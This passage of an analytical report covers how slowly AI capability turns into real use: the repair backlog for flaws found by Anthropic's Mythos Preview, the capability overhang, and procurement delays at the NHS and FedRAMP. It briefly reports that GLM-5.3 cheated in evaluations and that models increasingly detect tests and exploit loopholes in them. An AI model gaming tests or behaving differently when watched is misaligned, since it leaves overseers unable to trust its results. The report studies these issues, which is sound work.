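| Fix installed by most users | No count | No count |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23, so the backlog roughly tripled. Many of the reports went out in the autumn, so maintainers had little time to act on them. But repair does not seem to have sped up much. Maintainers had fixed 421 flaws by early September, according to Garrity, which implies 20 to 27 fixes a week both before and after that point. At that pace the backlog would take nearly four years to clear, although some of the reports will turn out to need no fix.

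The work slowed even before it reached the maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws, about 17%, and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that early users also needed people to direct and check the model's work. In October, Anthropic began offering projects regular scans whose findings the maintainers check themselves. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of people to validate findings. The scans shortened Anthropic's queue partly by moving work to the maintainers. At curl, 19 of 34 such reports were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided in early November.

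The least favorable count comes from VulnCheck, a security company where Garrity works. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) finds 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws had been sent to maintainers but had no recorded fix.

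KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, explains why VulnCheck's count of 217 differs from Anthropic's 629. VulnCheck used the ledger's status for each flaw, whereas Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied. By Anthropic's count, maintainers fixed about 208 flaws in the two months for which VulnCheck counted 15. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates also rose from two to about 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise isn't evidence that other people were finding the flaws first, as VulnCheck took it to be.

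All three have an interest in the answer. Anthropic sells the model, VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, and KIberblick runs a small AI scanner. But none of them disputes that fixes lag far behind discoveries. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws reported to them.

In a 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. By then, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and an average over finished repairs leaves out the slow ones. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By mid-November, some serious flaws had gone more than 90 days without public disclosure, past the deadline in Anthropic's policy.

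Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In the three weeks before the May update, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to fix over 2,100 flaws. By then, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws Anthropic had sent them. The two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, and Anthropic was promoting a product, but such a large gap suggests that the speed of repair depended more on who had to fix the flaw than on which model had found it. Anthropic also attributes the gap to who makes the repair, since a company can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer.

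Large software companies were also releasing more fixes. According to Anthropic, the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expected the number of its new fixes to keep growing for some time. Anthropic chose these examples, and they do not show how much of the work Mythos Preview did.

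Users then have to install each fix. Anthropic warns that most users may not have installed the fixes for the flaws it counts as fixed. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to research by the rating agency Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine covered in October. A model that is better at finding flaws does not shorten that wait, and a customer who suddenly gets five times as many fixes as usual has more to test before installing them.

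Security researchers have traditionally given a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, from January 2027, because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The policy change took only seven months from the launch of Glasswing, but Anthropic did not need anyone else's agreement to make it. Anthropic allows exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and acknowledges that the new deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers.

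### A head start of about five months

Anthropic's restriction did not bind its rivals, unlike the wartime secrecy orders, which had the force of law. In June, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain and three allied countries warned about the speed and scale of AI-assisted threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from hostile users.

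By early September the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in one test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, judge in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it significantly increases what malicious users can do. Its test scores may be inflated, however. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular caught it breaking the rules in some evaluations. But if the two models are roughly comparable, the selected defenders had a head start of about five months.

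There was no obvious wave of attacks early in that period. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) took that view in May, when few attackers could have had such a model.

Attackers could download GLM-5.3 by September, but there is little public evidence that they soon used it for serious attacks. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, though attackers seldom announce which model they used. By 9 November, VulnCheck knew of real attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery it credits to Anthropic. That count excludes attacks on flaws that other people or models found, so it is unclear how quickly attackers adopted the new models.

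Attackers have good reasons to adopt a new model quickly. They need no contract or legal review, and a failed attempt does them little harm. They may need only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to worry about every flaw. In this case, though, defenders started first because Anthropic gave them early access. Their work then piled up at stages that attackers can skip, such as checking reports, testing fixes and persuading users to install them. Attackers can also benefit from their first use of a model without changing how anyone else works, so they would have a speed advantage even if defenders had no rules to follow.

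The head start did some good. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, attackers would have had it on the same day as the public. By the time a comparable open model was released, open-source maintainers had fixed about 420 flaws, and companies had fixed many more in their own products. But Anthropic had by then found about 26,000 possible flaws in open-source software and had not reported most of them to anyone who could repair them. The speed at which people could check and repair the rest would have limited the benefit of a longer restriction.

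The partners' quick start is weak evidence about a much larger jump. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that public models were already good at this work in 2025 and that Opus 4.6 brought a notable improvement in February 2026, so the partners' security teams had not skipped any versions. They specialized in a narrow field where a working exploit can confirm a flaw immediately, and the new model was months ahead of the ones they knew. People given a model several years ahead, for work where mistakes take longer to show, might need far more time to start using it.

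Repairs may not be as slow after a larger jump either. Mythos Preview increased the number of known flaws much more than the number of people available to deal with them. A model that was as good at writing and testing repairs as at finding flaws could do much of the maintainers' work, but they would still have to decide whether to trust its changes, and users would still have to install them.

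## How much of existing models' ability goes unused

The backlog of unrepaired software flaws is one example of a capability overhang, the gap between what released models can do and what people use them for. If the gap is already wide, a much better model might only widen it at first.

Nobody can directly observe how much of existing models' ability goes unused. A company's records show what people asked its model to do, but not what else they could usefully have asked. Researchers therefore need a stand-in for full use. They have compared typical users with heavy users, countries with one another, and the tasks people give to AI with the tasks AI could in theory speed up.

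### Typical users and heavy users

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) treats heavy users as a stand-in for people who get the most out of existing models. It counts reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model writes while working through a problem before it answers. Harder questions generally need more of them. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay $20 a month for the same models and tools, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber.

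OpenAI made a similar comparison across more than 70 countries and found that the leading ones used three times as many reasoning tokens per user as the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. A likely reason, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that a $20 subscription takes up a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who subscribe there may be unusually keen. The ranking may therefore depend more on who subscribes than on how well a country uses AI.

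A sevenfold gap between users is compatible with an overhang of almost any size. Suppose typical use is 100 tokens a day and heavy use is 700. If each person's work could benefit from 10,000 tokens a day, both users leave most of the model's ability unused. If the typical user only has 100 tokens' worth of questions, that user has no overhang. The ratio would also still be seven if everybody doubled their use. OpenAI concedes that heavy users are an imperfect proxy because their usage does not show how much the model could do.

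The German technology site Heise raised other objections in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*. It pointed out that OpenAI would gain most from heavier use, and that OpenAI treats the use of reasoning as if it were productivity. OpenAI's report noted that 19% of regular ChatGPT Enterprise users had never tried its data analysis tool, but Heise replied that some of them may have no data to analyse. OpenAI also can't see what people in each country do with its competitors' models.

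In OpenAI's survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. This is some evidence that deeper use helps, but people whose work suits AI would probably both use more features and save more time. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang by the value that people capture, which is more relevant, but measures it by the same sevenfold gap in computing. Computing is an imperfect measure of value because someone who needs three attempts to get a usable answer can use more tokens than someone who gets it the first time.

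The same problem affects a newer comparison between companies. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, from August 2026, ranks business customers by how much text the company's models produce per active user. In January, the top 10% of firms produced 2.6 times as much per user as firms in the middle of the ranking. By June the ratio was 8.3, though all of them could use the same models. Over that period, many customers moved from chatting to giving longer jobs to the programming agent Codex, which accounted for 64% of output by June. An agent produces far more text than a chatbot, so a firm that adopted one would rise sharply in the ranking whether or not it benefited in proportion. OpenAI also re-ranks the firms each month, so the top firms in June were not necessarily those of January.

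An earlier edition, OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, reported that leading firms used 3.5 times as much AI per worker as typical firms, up from twice as much in April 2025. It defined leading firms by the 95th percentile, so its figures and the later ones do not form a single series. The number of messages explained only 36% of the gap, and the rest came from longer and more complicated work in each message.

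### Possible tasks and observed tasks

In March 2026, Anthropic tried to compare how much models are used with an outside estimate of what they can do. It took a US government database of the tasks in about 800 occupations and gave each task its score from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. The score is 1 if a language model alone could make the task at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do that, and 0 otherwise.

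Anthropic then checked which of the feasible tasks people were doing with Claude at work, counting a task as covered if it appeared often enough in Claude's traffic. A covered task received full weight if Claude did it with little human involvement and half weight if a person worked on it with Claude. Anthropic then averaged the results for each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that take up more of workers' time.

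Computing and mathematical occupations had a theoretical score of 94% but an observed score of 33%. Office and administrative jobs had a theoretical score of 90%. Computer programmers had the highest observed score of any occupation, at 75%. 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had a score of zero.

The observed score can be too low or too high, so it doesn't show that about 60% of models' ability in computing goes unused. Because of the half weights, a profession that used Claude for every task, but always with a person involved, would score only 50%. Anthropic also counts only Claude, so a programmer who does everything with ChatGPT adds nothing to the score. But a task counts as covered once enough people have used Claude for it, even if most workers in that occupation never have.

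The theoretical score has problems too. It dates from early 2023, when models were far weaker, so it may leave out tasks that they can now do. Yet only 3% of Claude's observed use fell on tasks with a score of 0, so the old ratings had not missed much of what people did. A larger problem is that a model may be able to double the speed of a task before people can use it for that task. The 2023 study gave full marks to authorising drug refills, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. The law, the pharmacy's software or the need for a human check might each prevent it. Where somebody still has to build the software, the ability goes unused because of a product delay rather than because users are neglecting an available tool.

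The newest edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, from June 2026, added a third estimate. Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 Claude users, whose usage it could also observe, what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the observed scores for their occupations and lower than the theoretical ones.

The true overhang seems to lie somewhere between the two, but the questions differ. A lawyer might think AI could double the speed of every task but do none of them alone. Anthropic also notes that the survey mostly reached people who use AI more than others in their occupation, which would raise their answers above the observed scores. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgment and an understanding of the situation. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about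 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did.

A survey independent of AI companies' records gives a better picture of how many people use AI for a given task. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 US adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker up to ten important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which AI helped with. Two in five tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but none exceeded 70%. In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used AI.

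Bick and colleagues also explain why conversation records can be misleading. Software that sorts conversations usually has no information about the user's job. It may file a lawyer's request to tidy up a contract under editing documents, which makes drafting contracts look like something nobody does with AI. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data fell under editing, although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that lists it as a separate task. When the researchers compared their own results with records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, no two of the four sources matched closely on which tasks people do with AI.

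Predictions of where AI could be useful explained only 5% to 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on the score used. Clerical workers used AI less than predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skill. Some other workers used it far more than predicted. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Equitable Growth's summary of the study, reports that 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, about twice the predicted rate. A list of possible tasks can therefore miss useful applications and include impractical ones.

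### When ChatGPT began to choose the model

People can use some of the unused ability by changing a setting, without new software or a reorganised office. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a slower model that reasoned before answering generally had to select it themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, it added a router, software that analyses each question and sends it to either a fast model or a reasoning model.

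On 10 August, a few days after the release, Altman said that the share of free users using a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) remarked that the figures showed how few people had been using the old menu to get a better model. Most of the rise seems to have been immediate, since SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reported that the number of free users using reasoning models grew sevenfold on the first day, and the number of paying users almost 3.5-fold.

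OpenAI was also raising its limits on reasoning use at about that time, which could have had a similar effect. But according to Dataconomy, Altman gave the growth in use as a reason for the higher limits, so they probably came too late to explain much of it. Publicity around the new model may have contributed more, though it is unlikely that millions of people decided on the same day to look for a reasoning model. A default can evidently remove part of an overhang in days.

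The benefit to users is harder to judge. A user counted as reaching a reasoning model if the router sent one question there, even if the fast model would have answered it just as well. On 11 December, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, though they could still choose a reasoning model by hand. This suggests that many free users did not value automatic switching.

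The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. These models also cost OpenAI more to run. OpenAI said free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience, but it kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers. With a default, people don't need to know that a better model exists, but the wait and the cost of running it remain. Free users did not want some of the ability they had left unused before August if it came with those delays and costs.

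### Are users or models holding back use?

In *The Overhang*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) concludes that the abilities of existing models "are barely being used". In September 2026 he had GPT-6 Astra turn Zork, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a 3D game, and had Fable 5.1 reconstruct Umberto Eco's library from videos and photographs. Each would have taken people weeks. Executives at OpenAI and Microsoft made the same argument at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*, though it is also convenient for companies whose customers aren't getting much from their products.

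On this view, users and organisations are the bottleneck, and a capability jump would mostly add to the ability already going unused. Patel argues instead that the models lack something the work requires. If so, they have less unused ability than they appear to, and use would surge once a model supplied what was missing.

| | If users and organisations are the bottleneck | If models lack something the work requires |
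|---|---|---|
| People doing the same work with the same model | Some use it for far more than others | Nearly everyone stops at the same tasks |
| Skilled users with unlimited access | Do most of what the model could do | Still leave many "possible" tasks to people |
| Better model, with nothing else changed | Use rises slowly | Use rises quickly |
| Better training, same model | Use rises | Use hardly changes |

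The first row favours the view that users are the bottleneck. Bick and colleagues found large differences between people doing very similar work, whereas an ability missing from the models would hold all of them back alike. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives told him a few teams of two or three people in almost every company have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the company as a whole has not. These are executives' impressions of their best teams, which may have had the most suitable projects, but other employees could presumably have used the same models.

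AI companies' own staff are the closest we have to skilled users with unlimited access, and they get more out of the models. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how long a task well suited to AI takes them when they use it. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it took a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Some of the difference must come from the kind of work each group does, since AI helps more with programming than with most other work.

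However, the history of use inside these companies suggests the opposite. The number of non-developers at OpenAI who use Codex grew twelvefold from August 2025 to mid-2026, according to OpenAI. Its legal team generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in the previous November, The Next Web reports. Those lawyers already worked at an AI company in November, with colleagues who knew the models well. The most likely reason they used the tools so much less then is that the tools were not yet good enough for legal work. The lawyers may also have needed time to learn. As The Next Web points out, all these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the product.

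OpenAI's business customers show the same pattern. Between February and the summer of 2026, their number of weekly Codex users grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, but only fivefold in engineering. The legal figure is so high partly because hardly any lawyers used Codex to begin with. OpenAI attributes the difference partly to code already containing most of the context, as Patel did, and partly to tests showing whether code works. In other jobs, agents became useful only as the models and tools improved.

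Existing models still lack some abilities. Mollick describes a study in which Google researchers placed an AI agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. The agent got a lot of work done, but when someone casually asked how a poster was coming along, it posted a link to an unfinished draft that its owner had not wanted anyone to see. It also bothered senior people with minor problems. Neither a test of whether an agent can produce a good poster nor a list of tasks that AI can do twice as fast would reveal this weakness. Better training for the team would not have helped much.

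Releasing a new model with nothing else changed would give the clearest evidence, but companies rarely do that. Use of OpenAI's agents rose about 2.5 times in the week after it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). In the same month, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which brought agents to people who do not program, and Altman repeatedly reset the caps on use to encourage adoption. The rise is consistent with the old model having held back use, but the new product and more generous limits could also have caused it.

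People who use a model more also may not be able to absorb everything it produces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees instead built tools to keep track of the agents. This limit would matter much less if a new model were so reliable that nobody had to check its work, but a model that was only faster, or could take on more jobs at once, would add to the unread output.

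Researchers could use existing records to separate the two explanations better than they have so far. They could look for tasks that models should in theory be able to do but that even the heaviest users in an occupation avoid. If the best accountants use AI to reconcile accounts and most others do not, the model is good enough for at least some of that work. If none of them lets it sign off on an audit, the cause is more likely a missing ability or a legal rule, and more training for accountants would make little difference.

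An experiment would be more convincing. A company could randomly assign its staff to get the old model, the old model with training, a much better model, or the better model with training. It would have to keep the interface, price and usage limits the same, and measure finished work instead of tokens. If the better model alone led people to use AI for many more tasks within weeks, the old model's limited ability had been keeping use low. If that happened only among staff who also had training, a much better model released all at once would have most of its new ability go unused until people learned how to use it.

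## Delays from procurement, security review and access to data

Staff cannot learn to use a better model until their employer gives them access to it. A hospital or government department first has to find the money, compare suppliers, sign a contract, check security and data protection, connect the product to existing records, train people and arrange to monitor the results. A better model can shorten some of this work, but not the wait for the next committee meeting or annual budget. If requests come in at random times, that wait averages about two weeks for a committee that meets monthly and six months for an annual budget.

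### AI for chest scans in English hospitals

In July 2023, NHS England, which oversees England's National Health Service, launched a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts, public organisations that each run one or more hospitals. The tools moved urgent scans up the queue and marked possible signs of disease, including lung cancer. Trusts bought them through 12 regional networks.

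Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied ten of the networks between March and September 2024. The team, led from University College London, held 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. It also looked closely at two trusts in each of three networks.

| | Plan | What happened |
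|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites |
| Trusts using the tools | 66 | 24 by November 2024, 43 by June 2025 |

In June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, 23 of the 66 trusts (35%) were still not using the tools.

Central funding spared the trusts most of the usual wait for a budget, but they had to supply figures on their existing performance to get the money. Seven networks struggled to do this quickly because the figures came from separate computer systems.

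Each network then held a tender and received between four and nine bids, all from suppliers that had already passed national checks on medical safety, data protection and computer security. The panels that compared the bids included radiologists and IT specialists, but some members doubted they could tell the products apart. Suppliers sent large amounts of technical documentation and did little to adapt their bids to local computer systems. A product far ahead of its competitors would make the choice easier, particularly if the supplier could demonstrate it on the hospital's own equipment.

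Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* reports that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. Every network received queries from losing suppliers, some of whom alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. In some networks one trust handled the contract for the rest, while in others each trust arranged its own, and sorting this out took several more weeks. A better product would not have solved either problem, and it might have made the supplier disputes worse, since suppliers have more reason to fight over a more valuable contract.

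Each trust then had to connect the tool to its software for storing and reporting scans. Trusts used different systems, so engineers often had to repeat the work at each one. One network had already standardised its systems and could do the work once. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a common platform, which delayed the AI tools but should make the next purchase easier. AI agents might do some of this engineering.

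They could do less about the approvals for data protection and patient safety. Trusts had their own forms and committees, and many were unwilling or unable to process another trust's paperwork. Some committees met infrequently. One trust reached a decision faster because its safety officer joined a longer project meeting and went through the hazards there.

Staff needed training as well. In most networks, the supplier taught a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues. Doctors had to fit the training around a busy winter. Some senior clinicians asked who would be accountable if the AI missed a disease, which the training did not cover.

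Almost none of these reasons for delay concern how well the tools read scans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a purchase takes 18 months, with six spent on engineering and testing and 12 on contracts, committees and legal review. Even a model that eliminated the engineering and testing would cut the wait by only a third.

The study is weaker evidence about a tool that offers a much larger benefit. Staff had to interpret each scan themselves before they looked at the AI's reading, which limited the time the tools could save. If a tool could have cleared a hospital's backlog, managers would have had a much better reason to hire project managers and call extra meetings. Interviewees said dedicated project managers made an important difference. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, a wider evaluation of the same programme, recommends allowing more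 time or adding capacity to get the work done faster. The 12 months in the example are therefore not fixed. But a tool that read scans without a doctor would also have needed new rules, because the programme required people to make every decision.

The figures may also overstate the delay for a hospital's second AI purchase. Ramsay and colleagues found that AI was so new to the trusts that they had little guidance on how to buy it. But these trusts also had central funding and weekly national meetings where they could share advice, which most buyers lack.

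Even after a hospital starts using such a tool, patients may not benefit much. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* describes a randomised trial in five NHS trusts in which AI flagged abnormal X-rays so that radiologists could read them early. This did not significantly reduce the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis. The trial didn't change the rest of the patient's care, so a patient whose X-ray reached a radiologist sooner could still wait just as long for the next test. One network in the earlier study did change the next step. It introduced a code for X-rays that strongly suggested cancer, and patients given that code were supposed to have a CT scan within 72 hours.

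### Security review in the US government

Security assessment has a better record of getting faster. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services (software and computing run on a supplier's machines) before US government agencies use them. In late 2024, final authorisation took more than a year, and sometimes nearly two (FedRAMP, 2025). Little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

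By June 2025, reviews under the older process took 30 days or less from submission to authorisation, according to FedRAMP (2025). GSA (2025), the agency that runs FedRAMP, put the time at about five weeks. It counted 114 authorisations in the first ten months of the fiscal year, more than double the total for the whole previous year. Because the improvement came quickly and mostly without a new process, much of the earlier delay was probably time spent waiting in a backlog. But the 30 days exclude the time a supplier needs to prepare its documents and have an independent assessor check them.

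FedRAMP announced a more ambitious reform, called 20x, in March 2025. Suppliers used to describe their security in long documents. Under 20x, they report measurable indicators, many of which software can check automatically. FedRAMP also gave AI services priority, and its changelog shows that it put ChatGPT on the priority list on 2 September 2025.

ChatGPT had to wait at least six months for certification at its current level. The pilot for that level opened on 18 November 2025, just after a six-week government shutdown, and the first authorisations came on 6 March 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). The pilot received 14 qualifying submissions, and six more services had passed by late April.

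The full process opened that summer, and FedRAMP began taking applications for Class A, the entry level, on 3 August (*Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*). Three months later, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that seven services had reached Class A. The AI search company Perplexity had just become the first to earn a full certification at Class C, the most common level, which roughly corresponds to the old "moderate" level. Another 14 or so services, including ChatGPT, held Class C certifications from the pilot, and nearly 100 products had begun the process.

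At a rate of eight full certifications in three months, certifying 100 products would take about three years. The rate will probably rise as suppliers and reviewers get used to the process, and some of the 100 may not be ready to apply. But suppliers are also joining quickly. FedRAMP received nearly 30 requests for a listing, the first formal step, in less than a month (FedRAMP, 2026). After a large capability jump, many software companies would build new products around the same model and apply at about the same time. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each company would wait longer, even if the review was short.

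The rules themselves impose some waiting periods. Anecdotes, a company that sells compliance software, says that Class C requires at least six months of past security measurements. A supplier can collect these before it has a new model to sell, so the rule delays a start-up much more than a developer that already serves the government, even if their models are equally good.

FedRAMP's experience shows that institutions do shorten their procedures when officials think the stakes are high enough, but that such a reform can take a long time. FedRAMP took over 17 months to get from announcing 20x to its first full certification, and the White House had ordered a faster process months before the announcement. A similar reform started only after a one-step release would do little for agencies in the first year. A reform finished before the release would help from the first day, so a jump in 2027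 should meet less delay at this step than one in 2024 would have.

Agencies can also save time by doing some steps at the same time. The Department of Veterans Affairs clarified in July 2026 that a supplier can win a cloud contract without already having FedRAMP certification (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). If negotiating a contract takes six months and the security review takes four, doing both at once takes six months instead of ten.

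Each agency still decides whether to use a certified service. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* explains that certification gives an official in each agency enough information to make that decision. Perplexity's certification, for example, made it possible for two agencies, the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture, to use its service.

The last step is to monitor the service once people are using it, but agencies do not always finish setting up monitoring before then. In June 2026, government auditors told the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services, according to *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026). These agencies were evidently using cloud services without complete monitoring. Such gaps would matter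 more for an AI system that acted without a person checking each result, because monitoring might then be the only way to notice a mistake.

### Replacing the model under an existing contract

An agency that already has an approved AI service can avoid most of these steps when the supplier adds a better model, much as ChatGPT subscribers could select GPT-4. Government rules used to prevent agencies from upgrading this quickly.

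Under the process described in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, a supplier needed the agency's approval to add a model to an approved AI service. The supplier met the agency's official and wrote a change request, and an independent assessor planned the tests. Once the official approved both, the supplier made the change, the assessor tested it, and the official decided whether to accept the result. Ignyte, a compliance company, estimates that such requests can take three to four months. FedRAMP called the process a "devastating bottleneck" that slowed the government's adoption of new technology.

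FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out new rules, which suppliers could start to adopt in July 2026 and will generally have to follow in 2027.

| Change to an approved service | Older process | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a model, without exposing government data to new services | Agency approval before the change | Notice within 10 business days after the change |
| Adding an AI capability that affects government data in a new way | Agency approval before the change | Notice at least 30 business days before the change, and again at least 10 days before |

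The rules for notifying government customers of a model change depend mainly on what happens to the data. A supplier could replace a model that writes mediocre summaries with one that writes excellent legal analysis and wait up to two weeks to tell those customers. An agency's staff might therefore get a model released all at once almost as soon as the public did. If the new model also needed to send documents to another company's service, the agency would get six weeks' notice, which is still much less time than a new purchase takes.

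A very large jump might not qualify for the quicker treatment, because a change that gives customers new responsibilities or alters the service's risks belongs in the slower category. A model that could hack into other systems might do both. The supplier decides which category applies but must keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. During an emergency, suppliers can make even major changes before providing the paperwork.

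Existing contracts help only if the jump comes from a company that the buyer already uses. Sixteen suppliers bid for the English hospital contracts that Ramsay and colleagues studied, and the hospital networks chose tools from only two. If one of the other 14 had released a far better product the next day, those hospitals would have had to find a way out of a contract or run another tender. A general AI service that offers models from several developers would reduce this problem, since it could add the new model itself.

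The quicker route helps less with new uses. Suppose an agency already uses a model to draft a benefits officer's letters and now wants it to decide who receives benefits. The agency would have to connect the model to the case records, work out how people could appeal, and perhaps change the law.

### Staff who do not wait for approval

People can also use AI at work before their employer approves it. The AI Futures Project argues that this has already happened in medicine and law. It cites a study from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. A doctor on its team finds the first figure believable and says that colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask the AI to check it for problems. Courts have found out that some lawyers used AI only because they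 cited cases that did not exist.

These figures are too old to describe late 2026, and they include use that employers didn't allow, so a lawyer who secretly uses ChatGPT counts the same as one whose firm pays for an AI research tool. The figures are also higher than one would expect from Bick and colleagues' more recent task-by-task survey, in which fewer than half of workers in most occupations used AI. People may say they use AI after trying it a few times, so a survey about a profession as a whole can give a high figure even when AI helps with only a small part of the work.

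Still, unapproved use can bring the uptake delay close to zero for anyone with a phone. It also avoids the caution that slows official purchases. In 2025, an update made the chatbot Grok call itself "MechaHitler", and its owner briefly took it down. The AI Futures Project points out that millions of people went on asking it for facts once it was back. A hospital committee would probably have been more reluctant to keep using it.

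Unapproved use shortens the reorganisation delay much less. A doctor can describe a case to a chatbot, but cannot connect the chatbot to the hospital's records without the IT department. The hospital also cannot plan around help it does not know about. If a chatbot catches errors in every treatment plan, the hospital might be able to drop one of its other checks, but only if managers know that doctors are using it and can rely on them to continue.

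Such use may pressure managers to approve a tool. If half the doctors already use a chatbot on their own phones, refusing to buy one no longer keeps patients' information away from AI, and an official version would at least come with a contract and some control over the data. In China, hospital managers acted first, installing DeepSeek within weeks, but most surveyed staff had never used it to write records.

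### When novelty lengthens the review

Reviewers save time when they can compare a new version with one they have already approved. Under FedRAMP's rules, if a supplier's independent assessment is out of date when the supplier applies, the assessor may check only what has changed since that assessment. But if it is more than nine months old, the supplier needs a full assessment (FedRAMP, 2026).

A one-step release leaves reviewers without a recent version to compare the new one with. As an invented example, suppose that a hospital needs two months to review each of five successive versions, but six months to review the fifth if it hasn't reviewed the others. Releasing only the fifth version would cut the hospital's total review time from ten months to six, but lengthen its wait for that version after release from two months to six. A hospital that skipped the intermediate versions would wait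 six months under either policy.

Past test results are also less useful if the new system behaves differently during tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it has become harder to test models reliably before release. More models can tell a test from real use, and more exploit loopholes in tests. A buyer who repeated last year's test on a much more capable model might get a higher score without learning whether the model was safe to use.

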